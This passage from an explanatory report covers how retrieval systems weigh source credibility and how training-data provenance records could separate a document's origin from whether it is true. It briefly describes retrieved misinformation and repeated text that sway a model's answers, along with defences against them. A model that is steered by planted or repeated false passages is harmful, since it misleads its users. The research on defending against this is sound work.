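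Other methods change how the model processes retrieved passages. *CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that adjusts attention, the part of a model that determines how much each word in the input influences the output. The method finds the attention components that matter most for the answer and reduces their attention to passages with low credibility scores. Deng and colleagues reported improvements of more than 20% on two sets of questions with misinformation among the passages. The method needs no retraining, but someone has to supply the scores, and it won't reduce the influence of a false passage that has a high score.

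Schuster and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to keep its source preferences when text is repeated. They kept one copy of the model fixed and gave it each conflict between sources without repetition. A second copy received the same conflict with one side repeated, and was trained to bring its answer closer to the fixed copy's. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while preserving at least 72.5% of the original preferences. It also worked on kinds of sources that were not in the training examples.

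The statements in that test were fictional, so neither side was true and the model improved only in consistency. On real questions, a model trained this way would be harder to mislead with copies of a social media post, but also harder to correct when a government agency is wrong and several private witnesses are right. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that no ranking of sources is right in every context, and that outside interests can capture institutions.

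Song and colleagues also warn that if an agent's choices later become training data, its preferred sites will appear more often in good answers, and the next model may prefer them more strongly. A reliability estimate based on past selections, unlike one based on checked claims, may never go down when a source gets worse.

### Claims too new to check

Despite these problems, there is a good case for ranking sources when news is breaking. An hour after an earthquake, no database contains the death toll and no independent count exists. The system still has to choose among a civil defence agency, an anonymous post and a site that copies both. If it ignores the sources' track records, it will choose by relevance, style and repetition, which are all easier to manipulate than a record built over years.

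In *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals*, Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2024) distinguish signals in a text, such as persuasion techniques, from signals about its context, such as a domain's reputation. They argue that these signals are especially useful when a claim is hard to verify.

Assistants also need the help most with breaking news. In the EBU and BBC study, 47% of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake had significant problems other than sourcing. The figure was 9% for answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, a fact that had been settled for years.

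A retrieval system should rank a source by its record on the kind of claim in question. An agency may be reliable on building codes and still publish early death tolls that are far too low, because rescuers have not reached most of the victims. An operator can check the agency's record on early tolls by comparing its past first reports with the final counts. A fixed ranking would also exclude a resident with a phone who is the only witness in a cut-off valley. The answer should include that resident's report and label it clearly.

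The system can also keep the source and the time in the sentence, writing "At 3 p.m., the civil defence agency reported 12 deaths" rather than "Twelve people died." The first sentence will still be true if the toll reaches 400 by the next morning.

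## Recording origin and checking truth separately

Developers can record where training data came from separately from whether it is true, much as a careful assistant distinguishes the two when wording an answer. Today's records cover origin in some detail but hardly cover truth, because their designers had other purposes.

### What dataset records are for

In *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) explain why developers, artists, researchers and regulators want provenance records. Most of the reasons are legal or practical. For example, a developer needs to know whether a dataset's licence permits commercial training. Longpre leads the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of AI and legal experts who trace the origins of popular text datasets and the terms for using them. Its audit of more than 1,800 datasets found that hosting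 sites omitted the licence more than 70% of the time.

Consent and privacy matter because regulators can enforce them. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app, delete algorithms it had developed from users' pictures.

Records also help people find and remove material. The image dataset LAION-5B was taken offline after reports that it included thousands of images of child sexual abuse, and the *New York Times* had its pages removed from Common Crawl. Such removals affect only the dataset, because Hohensinner and colleagues report that there is still no general way to erase data from a trained model. For security, a record can include a hash of each file.

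A false document can pass all of these checks. The battery company could license its press release to everyone, include no personal data in it and publish its hash.

The fields in the records reflect these purposes. Longpre and colleagues list ten main fields, including authenticity, consent, lineage, dates, private information and a log of who edited the record. The field closest to accuracy is "quality metrics", which could be just a score for how closely the text resembles Wikipedia. Elsewhere they write that tools such as content credentials "only authenticate the source or veracity of the data", as though source and veracity were interchangeable.

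In 2023, the Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of large companies, proposed its *Data Provenance Standards*, which cover source, lineage, legal rights, privacy, date, data type, method of generation, and intended use and restrictions. Bobbit's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* lists the baseline fields in more detail, from the dataset's title to its storage location. No field in either list concerns accuracy. The standards also label whole datasets, as Slaughter and May's *US Data & Trust Alliance announce first cross-industry standards for data provenance* points out, and one label for millions of pages would give little information about whether any particular page is true.

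IBM, which helped write the standards, tested them on its own process for approving new datasets. Approval took 58% less time for outside data and 62% less for IBM's own data, although IBM's *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024) acknowledges that other improvements made at the same time contributed. One of the test's two measures was "quality of data", but IBM's reviewers examined the accuracy of the forms describing the datasets, which can be accurate even when half the statements in the datasets are false.

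The standards body OASIS is now turning this work into an open standard. Its *Technical Committee Charter* rules out labels for misinformation, because such judgements are "beyond provenance" and users should make them separately. This separation is sensible but easy to overlook. OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026), which announced a draft in May, promises a way to track the "origin, movement, integrity, and quality of data", and a buyer could easily take "quality" to include truth.

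Other organisations use "trust" in a similar way. The AI Alliance's *Contribute to the Future of AI with Open, Trusted Data!* calls data trusted if its provenance and governance are "clear and unambiguous", so a well-documented archive of conspiracy theories would qualify. W3C is more careful in *PROV-DM*, its general standard for provenance on the web, which says provenance "can help those users to make trust judgements" but leaves the judgement to them.

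### What official texts require

Four official texts deal with the data behind AI systems, and they differ in what they require and whom they bind.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Requirements on origin | Requirements on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU summary template for general-purpose models | Applies | Types of source, large public datasets, most-used web domains | None |
| Article 10 of the EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Adopted, but does not apply yet | How developers collected the data and where it came from | Data as free of errors as possible for its purpose |
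| California's AB 2013, for generative AI | Applies | Sources or owners, licences, personal data, dates | None |
| *AI Data Security*, guidance from US and allied agencies | Voluntary | Provenance tracking, hashes, signatures | Accurate data, preferably from authoritative sources |

Developers of general-purpose models, including the large language models behind chatbots, must publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission issued a template for this summary in July 2025. It must include a list of the domains that supplied the most scraped text, normally the top 10%, and a description of how the developer respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content. Copyright holders can use the list to see whether a site was a major source, and researchers could use it to look for known propaganda sites. The template doesn't require developers to check for such sites themselves.

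The rules for these models have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began in August 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), which its research service last updated in October 2026.

Article 10 comes closer to addressing truth, because it requires training data to be relevant, representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete in view of the system's purpose. It covers the data's origin in a separate paragraph, so a developer cannot meet the requirement on errors just by documenting where the data came from. But the article applies only to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and not to general-purpose models as such.

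It also does not apply yet. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, delayed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. By October 2026, only one of the official technical standards meant to support these rules had appeared, on quality management, so developers still have no official standard for showing that a dataset is sufficiently free of errors.

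California's law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to post a summary of their datasets, including whether they bought or licensed the data, whether it contains personal information and whether they used synthetic data. Developers must also disclose whether they cleaned or modified the data, and why. A developer who had checked claims in the data could mention that there, but an answer that mentioned only removing duplicates would be equally valid.

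The May 2025 guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK combines origin and accuracy most closely. Its first recommendation is to use reliable and accurate data, rely on "authoritative sources" where possible, and track provenance. Much of what follows concerns integrity and security measures, such as hashes, signatures and encryption, and is good advice for protecting a dataset against tampering. But an authoritative source can still be wrong, and a developer who followed the advice on signatures and hashes would preserve its mistakes.

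The two binding rules that now apply to the largest language models therefore concern disclosure, and neither requires anyone to check a training document against the facts. In the United States, NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) for a documentation standard would limit its templates to fields "whose inclusion has broad consensus". That approach probably works better for recording licences and dates than for recording whether the data is true.

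### A record for one paper

A more useful record would give each property its own field. *Origin* would cover who issued the document and any later notices about it. *Integrity* would hold the hash and the date it was computed. *Kind of text* would distinguish research from fiction, advertising or a report of what others said. The record would also list the main *claims*, each with its *support* and the *date checked*.

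"Unknown" would be an acceptable entry in any field. A date beside it would mean that somebody had looked for evidence and found too little to decide, while a blank date would mean that nobody had looked. Without this distinction, users might mistake an unchecked claim for one that had passed a check.

The Cureus article on dark circles around the eyes shows how such a record would work. It was a genuine journal paper, but it mentioned the made-up disease bixonimania in passing, and the journal later retracted it.

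| Field | At publication, November 2024 | After the retraction, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Cureus, with three named authors and a DOI | The same, plus a retraction notice of 30 March 2026 |
| Integrity | The saved copy matches its hash | The saved copy still matches, but lacks the notice |
| Kind of text | Research article with a literature review | The same |
| Claim 1: bixonimania is an emerging form of dark circles | Cites one preprint | Contradicted, because researchers made the disease up |
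| Claim 2: patients with worse dark circles spent more time on screens | Rests on the study's own measurements | Unknown, because there is no independent check of the measurements |
| Date checked | Blank for both claims | April 2026 for both claims |

Claim 1 was false from the start, and only the record of it changed. A checker who opened the cited preprint in November 2024 would have found its "fifty made-up individuals" and could have entered "contradicted" sixteen months earlier. The retraction belongs under origin because it is something the journal did. It is a reason to recheck both claims, but it doesn't establish whether either is true. A single trustworthiness field would have changed from "good" to "bad" and lost the difference between the two.

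The wording of the fields matters too. During its test, IBM recommended asking suppliers which privacy tools they had used instead of whether the data was anonymised, because answering yes or no accurately required knowing several legal definitions. Truth fields should likewise describe what was done instead of giving only a verdict. A reader can examine "Compared with two independent studies on 3 April, both disagree", but has to trust the checker if the field only says "accurate: no". Describing the check also avoids the word "verified", which led most models in Kumar and Chopra's experiments to accept wrong answers.

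The checker also needs a provenance record. Longpre and colleagues propose logging every edit and who made it. A truth field needs such a log even more than a licence field does, because people have more reason to tamper with a truth field.

### Filling in the truth fields

The first step is to split the text into claims that make sense on their own. From the sentence "The bridge, which opened in 1932, is safe, the minister said," a program should extract two claims, that the bridge opened in 1932 and that the minister called it safe. If it extracts "the bridge is safe" instead, it wrongly attributes the minister's claim to the article. The program also has to replace words such as "it" and "last year" with what they refer to, so that someone can check the claim later.

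The next step is to search for independent evidence and decide whether it supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. The hard part is judging whether the evidence is independent. In 2024 a search for bixonimania would have found two preprints and two blog posts, all from the same team. A program that counted pages would have found four in favour and perhaps none against. A program that followed He and Yu's rule, which counts items separately only if they share no original source, would have found a single source and entered "unknown". To apply that rule, a program needs the origin fields to fill in the evidence fields, even though the two remain separate.

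Retractions are much easier to handle. A program can compare the DOIs in a dataset with a public list of retractions every day and reopen the claims in any paper that matches. This takes almost no resources, but it only works if the developer kept the DOI when extracting the text.

Checking can also start from a model's answer. If a model states something false, a developer will want to trace the claim to the training documents it came from, check them for other errors, and leave them out of the next training run.

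Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, tested how well this can work. They had language models write 3,537 encyclopaedia-style articles about invented subjects, such as people and places, then continued training nine existing models of up to about 8 billion parameters on them. They then asked the models questions whose short answers appeared in particular articles. Because the facts were invented, the researchers knew which article each correct answer should come from.

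They also wrote "anti-documents", which kept an article's subject, name and style but removed or changed the facts needed for the answer. A method that relies on resemblance will tend to pick these documents even though they don't support the answer.

Their best method turns each answer and each document into a list of numbers and gives every pair a score *s* for how well they match. For each answer, training reduces the quantity

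loss = −ln [ e^s(true source) / (e^s(true source) + Σ e^s(wrong document)) ],

where the sum runs over a set of wrong documents that includes anti-documents. If the true source scores 2 and a single wrong document scores 1, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are the other way round, it is 1.31. The method therefore learns to score a supporting document above one that merely looks similar. The table shows how often the true source, or a reworded version of it, was among the ten highest-scoring documents.

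| How the researchers put the question | Best ordinary search method | Trained scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 55.7% | 77.2% |
| With many words replaced by unrelated ones | 39.1% | 44.4% |
| Inside a role-play | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 59.2% |
| Indirectly | 12.0% | 17.7% |
| Average | 37.3% | 52.2% |

The comparison gave ordinary search an advantage, because the researchers used whichever of eleven methods did best for each model and type of question. On the two largest models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, MinHash, which matches wording, found the source at most 0.1% of the time.

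Tracing works worst on indirect questions, which are the most important type for false beliefs. Slocum and colleagues found that a model that has really absorbed a claim uses it in tasks that never mention it. The test was also small. A real training set contains billions of pages, many of which state the same fact, so there may be no single source to find. The scorer needs training examples with known sources, and it relies partly on the model's internal activity, which outsiders cannot see in most commercial models.

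Li and colleagues warn that a document's high rank is evidence that it supports the answer but does not prove that it caused the answer. They see the method as a way to give a human auditor a short list to read. Finding the source in the top ten about half the time is useful for that purpose, as long as the auditor does not treat an empty search as proof that the training data was clean.

### What checking would cost

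Checking every claim in a dataset would be very expensive. The web dataset FineWeb contains up to 15 trillion tokens. If one in every 50 tokens begins a checkable claim, that is up to 300 billion claims. At a tenth of a cent each, a low price for a check that involves searching for evidence, the bill would be as much as $300 million. Nobody would pay that to clean one dataset, and only the largest companies could comply with a rule requiring it. Longpre and colleagues raise the same concern about strict provenance standards.

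A developer could check far less and still learn a lot. Many claims appear on thousands of pages, so each distinct claim could be checked once and the result reused. Some errors also do much more harm than others. If 1% of the text concerns drug doses, diseases and other urgent medical matters, checking that part would cost about $3 million on the same assumptions. Medicine is a good place to start because it already has structured databases of facts, which Alber and colleagues have used to screen a model's answers. Product safety and election procedures might come next, since official records cover much of what people need to know about them.

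For the rest, a developer could estimate each source's reliability from a sample. If someone checks *n* randomly chosen claims and finds a share *r* of them true, the standard error of the estimate is

√(r(1 − r)/n).

With 400 claims and an estimated reliability of 0.9, the standard error is 0.015, so the true reliability is probably between 0.87 and 0.93. Checking 400 claims from each of 10,000 large websites would take 4 million checks. A program could do them for $4,000 at a tenth of a cent each, while human checkers at $5 a claim would cost $20 million. Separate figures for health, politics and other subjects would multiply the cost, but it would still be far less than the cost of checking the whole dataset. A sample cannot show which of the unchecked claims are false, so their truth fields should stay blank.

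These estimates assume the checker is right, and even a good one will make many mistakes when most claims are true. Suppose 2% of a million claims are false, and a program catches 90% of the false ones but also wrongly flags 5% of the true ones. It will flag 18,000 false claims and 49,000 true ones, so only 27% of its flags will be correct, and deleting everything it flagged would remove far more true claims than false ones.

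A flag should therefore lead to a second check. If a second program had the same error rates but made its mistakes independently, it would confirm the flags on 16,200 false claims and 2,450 true ones, so 87% of the confirmed flags would be correct. But two programs built on similar language models will share many mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller. For a claim about a drug dose, it would be worth having a pharmacist do the second check.

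### Disputes and the power to decide

Some questions have no settled answer, and some depend on values rather than facts. A record can mark these "disputed" and list the evidence on each side instead of giving a verdict. Often it can also separate a checkable part from the rest. In the sentence "The government's cruel policy cut benefits for 40,000 families", a checker can test the number without ruling on "cruel". But someone still has to judge which disputes are genuine, and an industry with enough money can make a settled question look open, whatever fields the record has.

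The worry about power is more serious. Whoever fills in the truth fields will influence what many models treat as true, and governments and companies would both like that influence. Even an honest checker can hold back knowledge. In the early 1980s, medical researchers mainly blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid. A program that compared claims with the medical literature of the time would have marked Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's early papers on a bacterial cause as contradicted. They later won a Nobel Prize for the discovery.

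A developer who had deleted those papers would have removed the correct explanation from the training data. A dated entry listing the evidence would have done less damage, because someone could have revised it as new studies appeared. This is a good reason to record the results of checks instead of using them to filter data automatically. Several independent organisations could also publish competing signed entries and let authors appeal them, and developers could choose which to use.

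Defenders of truth fields can also point out that developers already exercise this power. A quality filter may discard 90% of a crawl for reasons that are hard to inspect, and an author whose page it drops has nobody to appeal to. Published entries would make at least some of these decisions visible. This reply is only partly convincing, because an official label is a claim about what is true, unlike a filter that favours tidy prose. If most developers relied on the same checker, its mistakes would spread to all their models. It would be safer for the law not to require a particular checker, even if it required developers to disclose what they had checked.

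### Keeping false text

A model needs to learn about false beliefs as well as true ones. If its training data contains only what is now known to be correct, it cannot explain why doctors once bled their patients, recognise a new version of an old hoax or understand a worried parent. The earlier experiments with toxic text support a similar conclusion.

Separate fields help here because a developer doesn't have to delete every document marked "contradicted" and can decide what to do with each one based on the kind of text it is. A medical manual from 1820 could stay in the training data with its date, and a novel could stay as fiction. An advertisement for a fake cancer cure might be better kept out of general training and used in exercises where a model has to identify what is wrong with it.

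The difficulty is getting the model to use the label. The results of *Negation Neglect* suggest that putting "contradicted" at the top of the page is not enough. Rewriting the claim as a true statement about a belief, such as "In 1820 many doctors thought that bleeding cured fevers", looks more promising, since the sentence no longer asserts the falsehood. Another option is to pair false claims with direct corrections, as Raza and colleagues did. Before adopting either method widely, a developer should use indirect questions to test whether the model has learned that people once believed the claim or has come to believe it itself.
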